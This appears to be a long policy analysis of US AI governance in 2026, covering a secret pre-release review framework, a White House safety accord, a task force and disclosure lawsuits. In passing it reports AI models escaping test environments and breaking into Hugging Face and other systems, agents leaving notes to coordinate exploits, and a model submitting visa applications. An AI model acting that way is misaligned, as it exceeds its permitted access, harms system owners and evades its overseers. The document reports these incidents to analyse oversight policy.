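Less than two weeks after the signing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed export controls on two new models from Anthropic, one of the companies the administration was asking to volunteer. The models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for the general public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice, it took both models off the market. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials then worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models became available again.

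Next, on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said such vetting should not become the "long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to get wider access. OpenAI fully released GPT-5.6 on July 9. Later that month, Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

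Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", in comments to Politico that PYMNTS quoted. He blamed a lack of preparation, saying officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the experts they now needed.

Think tanks with quite different politics concluded that the review was not voluntary in practice. The centre-right Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on June 26 that the order had in effect set up an involuntary approval system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later made much the same argument.

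The evidence of compulsion is strong for June, when the government used a legal power against Anthropic, and OpenAI openly attributed its limited release to official pressure. The evidence is weaker for the framework that followed, because nobody has reported a threat against a company that declined to take part. But companies that had seen Anthropic lose its newest products had good reason to take an invitation seriously. In *NRA v. Vullo*, a case about speech, the Supreme Court counted an official's power over the person being addressed among the signs of coercion, and the Commerce Department had just demonstrated such power over AI developers.

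### The break-ins

The case for some kind of review became stronger in July, when two OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), a report for the conservative Daily Signal. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems three times.

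Meta made a similar disclosure in the week of the White House meeting. Its Muse Spark 1.1 model had gained internet access during a security test because a contractor, Irregular, had set up the test wrongly. The model then broke into an unnamed company's systems and changed them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) described this case and gave new details of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI researchers told a security conference that agents testing an unreleased model had begun leaving notes for one another in May, and that the notes had grown into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

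These incidents happened during the companies' own testing, before any release. A review in the last 30 days before a release could come too late to prevent such incidents, though officials might learn more from it about what a model can do.

### The meeting of August 4

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework had been ready by the deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and the official said "many more" companies were now involved. Just before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to ask the White House how it would assess models and why it had restricted Anthropic's.

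The staff-level meeting took place at the White House the next day. Several news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia sent people. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, put the total at more than ten companies and named the Office of the National Cyber Director as the host. Forlini's sources mentioned various smaller firms, but one of Nolan's said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. A month later, the administration had still not disclosed which companies were taking part, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) by Protect Democracy, a non-profit that had just sued for the framework's text.

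Officials presented the document but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that the companies that were supposed to follow it were essentially working from memory. If a company that was present later disagrees with an official about what the framework requires, only the official can look it up.

Accounts also differ on how final the document was. The official had called it complete, and Nolan reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Forlini described it as the current draft and said attendees had talked about another event, perhaps to continue the discussion. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials planned a public event in August to promote the framework, while telling companies they would not publish it.

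### What the sources describe

No outsider can check descriptions of the framework against its text. The table compares the published order with what people familiar with the meeting told reporters. Their accounts come mainly from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting.

| Subject | The order, which is public | The framework, according to anonymous sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either term |
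| Open models | No exemption | Outside the review for now |
| Officials in charge | The NSA director designates covered models | Various officials take part in the review, with no single office in charge |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review of a version as close to public release as possible |
| Security | Rules on confidentiality, insider risk and similar matters | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
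| Trusted partners | Developers and officials select them together | No clear list, and no word on whether foreign governments qualify |
| Incidents | No mention of public reports | No process for reporting them publicly |

If the sources are right, the framework changed the scope of the review. Under the order, a classified score determines whether a model is covered. The reported definition covers a broader range of dangers, since a national security risk need not involve hacking, but a narrower range of model types. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean" about what counts as a frontier model. Such a loose definition is much more useful to companies on good terms with officials, because they can ask what it means, than to a company that has never met them.

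It is unclear which employees the reported limits cover. Nolan took them to mean that a company's staff would have less access to their model while the government examined it. That would be a significant restriction because companies often use unreleased models internally, which critics have called a blind spot in earlier proposals for regulation. But the order lists insider-risk rules among the conditions for giving the government access, so the limits may apply only to federal employees. The framework's exact wording would probably settle the question.

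The framework's handling of open models has drawn the most attention. Developers of these models publish the weights, so anyone can download and modify them. The framework exempts open models from review, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and other reports. Axios reported that the framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Mitchell reported that officials had told companies the review might later include open models.

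A promise not to restrict open models after release does not explain why officials would not examine them beforehand. Nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded, so a test before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. There is a practical reason to leave out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, but it does not explain the exemption for American open models. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models. An unnamed source in the same report said the scheme relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which China does not care about. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought the exemption might even help Chinese companies.

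Lobbying could have influenced how the framework treats open models. Gao describes Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as members of an alliance for open models that opposes early limits on them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary the week before the meeting. But open models also have supporters inside the administration, and Nvidia was not among the three companies reported to have commented on the draft. The companies sent back marked-up copies, which would show what each one requested. Outsiders could compare the published drafts of the EU's code, but they have no draft of the US framework.

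### Objections to the secrecy

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and said the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules on AI, compared the framework to a rulebook for protecting the public. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," it wrote in a post quoted by Nolan.

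Critics of regulation disliked the secrecy too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Thierer and Americans for Responsible Innovation want very different amounts of regulation, but neither can tell how much the framework imposes without reading its text.

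Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected to the agencies hosting the framework as well as to its secrecy. She argued that AI oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", not in the national security apparatus. She had co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put oversight in a civilian agency. Publishing the framework would not fully meet her objection, because the NSA would still use a classified test to decide which models the framework covers.

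Some smaller companies and developers of open models told Nolan they worried that customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Others saw an advantage in the exemption, because companies trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer obstacles. Both effects are plausible, and the uninvited companies could not judge which was more likely without knowing the terms. Semafor reported a concern within the industry that such companies might not volunteer, which would hurt them and weaken the review.

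Early in September, more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and R Street on the right, and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Free Press. They wrote that the government had a "fundamental responsibility" to share the parameters of the review, and warned that secrecy could entrench the largest labs and damage public trust. They also wanted Congress kept informed. OpenAI had just released Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk, so what the government had tested was now a practical question.

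### The government's reasons

The White House has given little public defence of its decision not to publish the framework. It declined to comment to Axios on the day of the meeting and did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons. The fullest explanation on record came the day before the meeting, when an official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In September an official told Axios only that the White House was still working with industry on implementation. Mitchell reported two arguments for secrecy: national security and the fact that the document was still evolving.

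National security is a good reason to keep the benchmarks secret. Attackers could learn from published tests which skills the government fears most, and a developer could use them to tune a model to score just below the threshold. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, accepted this but told Mitchell that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". The order similarly classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. An attacker would learn very little from instructions on whom to contact, how long a review lasts and who can see a company's model. Officials could black out any sensitive details of how they store the models.

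That the document was still evolving is a weaker reason not to publish it, since the European Commission published drafts of its code while the text was still changing. Theresa Payton, a White House technology official under George W. Bush, told Mitchell in August that no one really understood what would get a model into trouble. In September, Axios found that companies still had basic questions about how to approach the US government and who would review their models.

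It is also unclear who should answer such questions. Gao reported that the White House had put no single department or official in charge of dealing with companies on AI regulation. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, led the work jointly with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under Bovens's definition, accountability requires an identifiable actor that has to explain its conduct. Because three officials led the work and the text is unpublished, a congressional committee would first have to find out which official had decided what.

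### What has come out since

Outsiders have learned a few facts about the framework but have seen none of its rules. In September the government released 132 pages of related records with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions, Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer. The framework was still unpublished when Trump and six companies signed the accord on September 29. Two weeks later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covered.

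On October 30 the administration refused to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirmed. Bot Mutiny, a little-known news site, reports in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) that the government's list of withheld records includes a seven-page file called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. One legal ground for withholding the file was that it contained classified information. That is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the file was classified later or is only partly classified.

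No copy appears to have leaked either. The draft order reached Politico within a day of the cancelled ceremony, but far fewer people had copies of the framework. The ban on photographs probably helped keep it secret.

### The testing centre and the White House

By November the Commerce Department's testing centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On November 8 an Associated Press story, which PBS News carried as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story called CAISSI an independent division of the department, and its headline said the change raised concerns about that independence.

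The June order does not mention the centre and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But the centre has its own testing agreements with companies and is one of the few parts of the government with experience examining frontier models. Its findings are most useful if companies and Congress believe nobody has adjusted them for political reasons. The White House was bargaining with the same companies over their conduct and had restricted Anthropic's products in June, so it had an interest in what the tests found.

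No public evidence shows that the White House changed a test result, and a President's staff have legitimate reasons to want early warning of a dangerous model. A formal arrangement could provide that warning and specify who receives the findings and who can alter them. An informal one is harder for Congress to examine and may leave fewer records to request under the Freedom of Information Act.

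## The White House accord of September 2026 and its deadlines

The White House kept its August framework private but published its next agreement with AI companies within hours. On September 29, 2026, President Trump held a closed-door lunch for technology executives, and he and the leaders of six AI companies signed a short safety accord. The accord set no dates, and the companies agreed to their first deadlines at another private meeting on December 3.

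The document's full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

### The lunch

The executives arrived after a bad few weeks for the industry. Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. In *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* (2026), Gold still expected the visitors to be "fêted" more than reprimanded, because the administration continued to reject broad AI rules. On the day, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating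 them, Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026).

Trump posted the seating chart, so outsiders know more about who attended than for most such meetings. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, names eight business leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Huang and Musk sat on either side of the President. Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson also attended. Nobody on that list represents a university, a union or a civil-society group.

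After lunch Trump took questions on the White House driveway for about 30 minutes with the executives lined up behind him, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), a Reuters report. The executives faced the press more as a group than they had after the White House meeting of May 2023. But the Associated Press wrote after Trump had described the accord that its details were not yet available, so the reporters probably had not read it. They could ask general questions, such as whether companies should regulate themselves, but not about the meaning of particular clauses.

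### Who signed

Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg and Huang signed for their companies. Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking at its developer conference. Musk was the sixth signatory. Some reports say he signed for xAI, while the White House lists his company as SpaceX, which took over xAI earlier in 2026. xAI had never publicly joined the White House's 2023 pledges, so Musk's signature was a gain for the administration.

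Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Nadella and Bezos attended. Both companies had signed the 2023 pledges and the Seoul commitments, and they develop their own models. The accord therefore covers fewer companies than the 2023 pledges, which eventually had 16 signatories.

### The four layers

The accord fills one page, with a second page for signatures. It describes four layers of control that companies should set up when they train and deploy frontier models. Mascellino summarises them:

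1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This includes risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. The company should also make sure that its models do not hack into systems or otherwise enter them in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems they find.
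3. **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the other layers, receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

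Publicly traded American companies check their accounts in much the same way, with bookkeeping controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee of directors. The arrangement makes sense for AI because a warning that managers ignore can still reach the board. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the lunch that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A working fourth layer might have taken those warnings to directors.

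The accord goes further into a company's internal affairs than the 2023 pledges, which included some outside testing of models but no outside check on a company's own controls. But it has no equivalent of the 2023 promises to label AI-made images and to publish each system's capabilities and limits. At Seoul, five of the six companies (counting xAI as part of SpaceX) had promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below a set threshold, and Nvidia joined them later. None of the accord's four layers includes a commitment to hold back a model. None involves a government either, since the company provides three of the layers itself and hires whoever provides the fourth.

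As a compromise on legislation, the accord states that it may eventually make sense to codify the measures in laws or regulations, but the signatories commit to them regardless. Basu called this a vague reference that keeps open the possibility of a tougher federal regime. The accord does not oblige any company to support such a law, but after signing it, the six would find it awkward to tell Congress that outside audits are unworkable.

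### "Morally binding"

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and called it "a form of protection". The comparison overstates the accord's force, because courts enforce a constitution and the accord creates no new legal requirement.

He also said the executives "understand that they have to self-police" and that there had been wide agreement on "self-regulation". He added that "we automatically have regulation with the Department of Justice, the FBI, all of that". On this view, companies run their own checks, and the police and prosecutors deal with crimes. That leaves a large gap, because failing to hire an auditor is not a crime and prosecutors usually act after the harm is done. They would also have trouble bringing a case if a model broke into a system without anyone at the company intending it, because American hacking law mostly punishes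 intentional acts.

A moral promise can still have some force. Six well-known people signed this one in public, which is more than the companies did for the August framework, and under Bovens's definition the consequences of a breach can be informal. The administration had also imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in June, so a signatory might reasonably fear that breaking the promise would lead to more than embarrassment.

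The participants disagreed about how much they had achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start".

### The disagreement over a slowdown

Earlier in September, Amodei had called for the leading companies to slow their development of AI. Musk and Altman had also wanted time for safety measures to catch up. Huang and Zuckerberg had played down the fear of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products. All of them except Altman attended the lunch.

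The Associated Press based its account of this split on public statements by named executives. But the executives made those statements before the lunch, and the report does not describe an argument in the room. Trump spoke only of "a lot of commonality" among the guests. Amodei's remark to reporters suggests that he wanted more than the text contained, though he did not say what he had asked for over lunch or whether anyone had refused.

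The accord is closer to Huang and Zuckerberg's position. Each company looks after its own models, and nobody slows down. Trump had ruled out anything stronger that morning, when he promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. A company can slow down alone, as OpenAI had just done by halting the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. The lunch brought together most of the people who could have negotiated a joint slowdown, which is much harder to arrange without government help because each company fears losing ground to the others and antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

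### Donations and public opinion

Several of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, came from people who run or invest in AI companies. Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million in 2025, according to federal records cited by Reuters. The programme for the launch of America.gov, a government AI service, also listed Google, Meta and SpaceX as sponsors. Trump attended that event on the same day as the lunch.

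These payments do not show that anyone bought the accord's light terms. Trump had already revoked Biden's testing rules in January 2025, so he already disliked regulation. Basu described Anthropic's chief executive as a "MAGA bogeyman", yet the company got the same terms as OpenAI. Still, the donations make it harder to defend holding the meetings in private. If the companies had commented on a published draft, outsiders could have checked whether the donors' requests fared better than other people's.

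A Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20 found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. It also found that 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, which the accord's text does not call for. The poll was taken before the accord, so it does not show what people thought of the four layers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

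On the driveway, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools. On October 4 he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the first report of it, named the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as its heads.

The director, Jay Clayton, became the chair. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists the other leaders as Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, and former venture capitalist Scott Kupor. All four are federal officials, which affects whether FACA covers the group.

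The SI Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15, which started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, gives the three subjects of the report:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure;
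- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends;
- model control and accountability.

Participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited by Bloomberg and repeated by Stan. The leaders did warn companies that slow reporting, inadequate repairs and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a reporting system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a working group on the accord.

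With this working group, legislators and reporters have two officials to ask about the accord's progress, and the companies have someone to answer to besides their own directors. The August framework had left this open. But the October warning named no consequences for a company that ignored it.

The officials do have some powers. Ferguson's agency, the FTC, can sue companies that deceive consumers, and has used that power against firms that broke their own privacy promises. Applying it to the accord would be difficult, because the agency would have to show that a promise about audits misled customers in a way that mattered to them. Investors might have a better claim. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and a company that gives investors a false account of its safety controls can face lawsuits.

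If the 120 days run from the first meeting, they end on February 12, 2027, less than two weeks after the accord's last deadline. That leaves the task force very little time to examine what the companies have done.

### The dates agreed on December 3

On December 3 Clayton, his three vice chairs and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, met representatives of the six signatories. Semafor first reported the deadlines, citing an administration official. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as calling the pact "nonbinding" but saying that the meeting "adds heft" to it. That evening the White House published the commitments on one of its X accounts. As is usual for a readout, the statement gave the results of the discussion but not the arguments. It also repeated the government's view that recent discoveries in cryptography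 posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

The dates in the table come mainly from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post that quotes the statement. The reported terms do not define success, so the third column gives the minimum that would satisfy their wording.

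| Due | Promise | What would count as meeting it | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Staff with that job | Enough people, or the authority to delay a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A signed contract | The audit itself, which has no completion date |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models entering systems in unexpected ways | A public description of the process and its timetable | Working controls |
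| December 31, 2026 | Prepare roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity | A written plan for each | Publication of the full plans |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Written standards that the company has adopted | A common minimum for all six companies |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | One meeting on the subject | Any published findings |

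The two subjects of the roadmaps come from The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Stan lists a single roadmap for technical safety controls, so the reports may describe the same promise but divide it differently.

The wording matters most in the last row. The White House wrote that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the end of January, so a company that tried and failed would arguably have met the commitment. The promise to announce a process is the easiest for outsiders to check, because an announcement is public. Even there, the controls are supposed to monitor models "around critical areas", which the statement did not define, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

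Faisal, writing for the little-known site Paktechstan, also reported that the task force and the companies would now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association. If so, officials would have one contact instead of six, but they might hear an agreed industry position before they heard about one company's problems. When researchers scored the 2023 pledges, the Forum's members included Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord, but not the signatories Nvidia and xAI. Unless its membership had changed, the Forum was a poor match for the group that signed.

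The run of safety frameworks published shortly before the Seoul deadline suggests that deadlines help. Anyone can download those frameworks, so METR could count the companies that had finished. But outsiders can't count private contracts or committee meetings unless the company or the SI Force reports them.

### The auditor clause

Only the third layer involves someone from outside the company, so the accord's value depends heavily on it. The text requires independence but leaves most of the arrangements to the companies.

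The company chooses and pays its auditor, and nothing in the reported terms gives the government a say. Companies pay their financial auditors too, and that has caused trouble. After the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor also earned large consulting fees from it, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act had independent directors choose a listed company's auditor and stopped auditors from selling many other services to the same client. The accord also gives independent directors a role, but managers may well have chosen the auditor before the board committee looks at the matter. Companies are to hire an auditor by December 31, while the committee need only aim to review compliance by January 31.

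A financial auditor checks accounts against published accounting rules, and a public board inspects the auditor's work. An AI auditor under the accord will check whether a company's controls work, but the minimum standards for those controls are not due until a month after the hiring deadline. Each company can write its own standards, so a cautious company with strict standards could get a worse report than a careless one with lax standards.

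The December statement also described the auditor's task differently from the accord. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are working, but the statement referred to an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". The difference matters because an auditor can find that staff followed every procedure without testing whether the model could still break into a hospital's network.

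Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, made a related criticism in November, pointing out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. For example, an assessor might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers might take as an endorsement of the whole system. The assessor might also have helped to design the controls it was judging.

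Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses, and would profit if the signatories adopted Desai's proposals for minimum qualifications and, in some cases, accreditation. That is a reason for caution about the remedy, but the gaps are plain from the clause. Some of Desai's other suggestions, such as disclosing commercial ties before the work begins and stating what the assessor left out, would not particularly favour Schellman. Desai also conceded that accountants and technical evaluators each lack expertise the other has. Assurance firms know how to examine governance and evidence, while technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers use them. The accord's phrase "auditor or evaluator" would let a company hire only one of the two and skip the work the other would do.

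The auditor reports to the board committee. The reported terms don't require the company to send the findings to the SI Force or publish even a summary, though Clayton's working group could ask for the findings. The committee's independence is also uncertain at a company with a dominant owner. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him.

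Under the accord, an auditor who found that a company's controls had failed would tell the company's directors, who would decide whether to tell anyone else. By contrast, a listed company has to publish its financial auditor's opinion, so investors learn when the auditor could not approve the accounts. The EU's code of practice also requires outside evaluation of some models, but it lets the European Commission demand the documents.

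## Lawsuits to open the meetings and the records

Outsiders who want to know more about the accord than officials and companies publish have to use the disclosure laws, and they can sue if officials refuse their requests. Courts have enforced those laws mostly against formal panels with named outside members. They have seldom applied the laws to private talks between officials and companies, partly because judges are wary of interfering with how a President gets advice.

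### The bar association's ratings

In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court decided whether FACA covered a private group that the government consulted but had not created. Since the 1950s, administrations had asked a committee of the American Bar Association, the main organisation of American lawyers, to rate possible federal judges in confidence. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, asked the association for the committee's reports and minutes, and sued in 1986 after it refused. Public Citizen joined the case.

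The case depended on the meaning of "utilized" in FACA's definition of an advisory committee. Justice William Brennan accepted that the Justice Department used the committee in the ordinary sense. But he called "utilize" a "woolly verb", because a literal reading would apply the act even when a President consulted his own party before choosing a cabinet. The Court held that the act did not cover a committee that a private association had set up, ran and paid for. Later courts have generally asked whether the government manages or controls the group.

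That reading matters for the accord because the SI Force reportedly now deals with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded and fund. If the Forum sends officials a joint recommendation, FACA probably does not apply, although this is the kind of collective industry advice that worried Congress in 1972.

The Court did side with the challengers on one point, holding that a person who cannot get information that FACA requires to be public is injured enough to sue. Someone suing under FACA therefore does not have to prove what the secret advice led to. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri*, by contrast, lost because they could not link officials' pressure to particular restrictions on their posts.

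### The health and energy task forces

In January 1993 President Clinton set up a task force on health care reform, made up of cabinet secretaries and White House officials and chaired by Hillary Clinton. A doctors' group, the Association of American Physicians and Surgeons, argued that the First Lady was not a federal employee, so FACA's exemption for all-government committees did not apply. In June the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, disagreed. Congress had authorised staff to help a President's spouse with official duties, and the court treated her as a government officer or employee under FACA.

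The court was less sure about a working group of more than 300 people that supported the task force, because it included temporary staff and consultants. It said that FACA covers a group that has an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose, and that gives advice as a group. A consultant may be a member if they attend regularly and participate fully, but not if they come to only one meeting. The court sent the case back for a judge to establish the facts. The task force had disbanded three weeks before the ruling. The White House released the working group's papers in 1994, the year the reform failed in Congress.

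This decision gave outsiders a way to challenge groups whose formal members were all officials, and two organisations tried it against Vice President Dick Cheney. President George W. Bush had created an energy policy group in January 2001 under Cheney's leadership, and it published its report in May. Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog, sued in July, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued later. They alleged that energy executives and lobbyists, including Kenneth Lay of Enron, had participated so fully that they were effectively members.

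The trial judge let the two organisations seek documents and names. The government fought that order up to the Supreme Court, which ruled in 2004 that the appeals court had to give more weight to the burden on the Vice President's office. In May 2005 the full appeals court unanimously ended the case. It held that an outsider counts as a member only if the President has given that person a vote on the committee's decisions or, where the committee works by consensus, a veto over them. An executive with neither could attend the meetings and persuade everyone there without becoming a member, just as a cabinet secretary's aide could.

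The rule lets judges decide most cases from the document that created the group, without searching a Vice President's files. It is also easy to satisfy, because officials who want a company's help can invite its executives to every session as long as those executives never formally get a vote or a veto.

FOIA yielded more records than FACA in the energy dispute because the Energy Department had its own files. After the Natural Resources Defense Council, another environmental group, won a court order, the department released about 11,000 pages in March 2002. They included an email in which the American Petroleum Institute had sent officials a draft executive order. Bush signed a similar order two months after that email. A list of the people the energy task force met became public only in 2007, when *The Washington Post* obtained it.

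Visitor records are another possible source of names. In 2013, the appeals court held that the public could not use FOIA to get the Secret Service's logs of visitors to the President's own offices. The public could still get logs of visits to offices in the White House complex that are subject to FOIA, so access again depends on which office hosts the meeting.

### EPIC and the national security commission

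The most clearly successful lawsuit involving AI was against the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and defence. The commission was the source of the $32 billion spending figure in the Senate's 2024 roadmap. Its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and it met in private from March 2019.

The privacy group EPIC sued in September 2019 for the commission's records and for access to its meetings. Government lawyers argued that FOIA did not apply because the commission only gave advice. Judge Trevor McFadden rejected that argument in December, because the law creating the commission called it an "independent establishment" and FOIA's definition of an agency includes establishments in the executive branch.

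The government then argued that a body covered by FOIA as an agency could not also be an advisory committee under FACA. McFadden ruled on June 1, 2020, that Congress could impose both sets of duties and had done so here. The commission had to open its meetings and make its records available, and it held its first public session that July.

The records EPIC obtained included slides from May 2019 on China's technology industry. They presented government surveillance as one of the first and best customers for AI, and listed China's wide use of facial recognition as one of its advantages. The journalist Naomi Klein drew attention to them in *The Intercept* in 2020. The slides described a competitor and did not recommend that the US copy it, but they showed critics a part of the commission's thinking that its published reports had not.

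EPIC had an easier case than the opponents of the two White House task forces. A statute had created the commission, and its outside members plainly had votes. Its final report was also nine months away when McFadden ruled, so the public could still watch part of the work.

### The suit for the AI review framework

Protect Democracy sued on September 1, 2026 to obtain the unpublished review framework. It had sent requests on August 7 to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), the organisation sought the framework's complete text and asked which companies were taking part and what law authorised the scheme. It asked the same questions about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July to coordinate the repair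 of software flaws.

Protect Democracy's complaint says that it is not asking for the classified benchmarks or the threshold at which the review applies. It gives three reasons for urgency:

- GOLD EAGLE relied on legal protections for companies that share cyber threat information, and those protections were due to expire on September 30. Congress would have to decide whether to renew them without knowing how the clearinghouse worked.
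- Companies were releasing new models every few weeks or months, so each round of reviews would be over before the public saw the rules.
- OpenAI and outside evaluators had published detailed reports on the Hugging Face break-in within about six weeks, but nobody could tell whether the government's review tested for the same failure.

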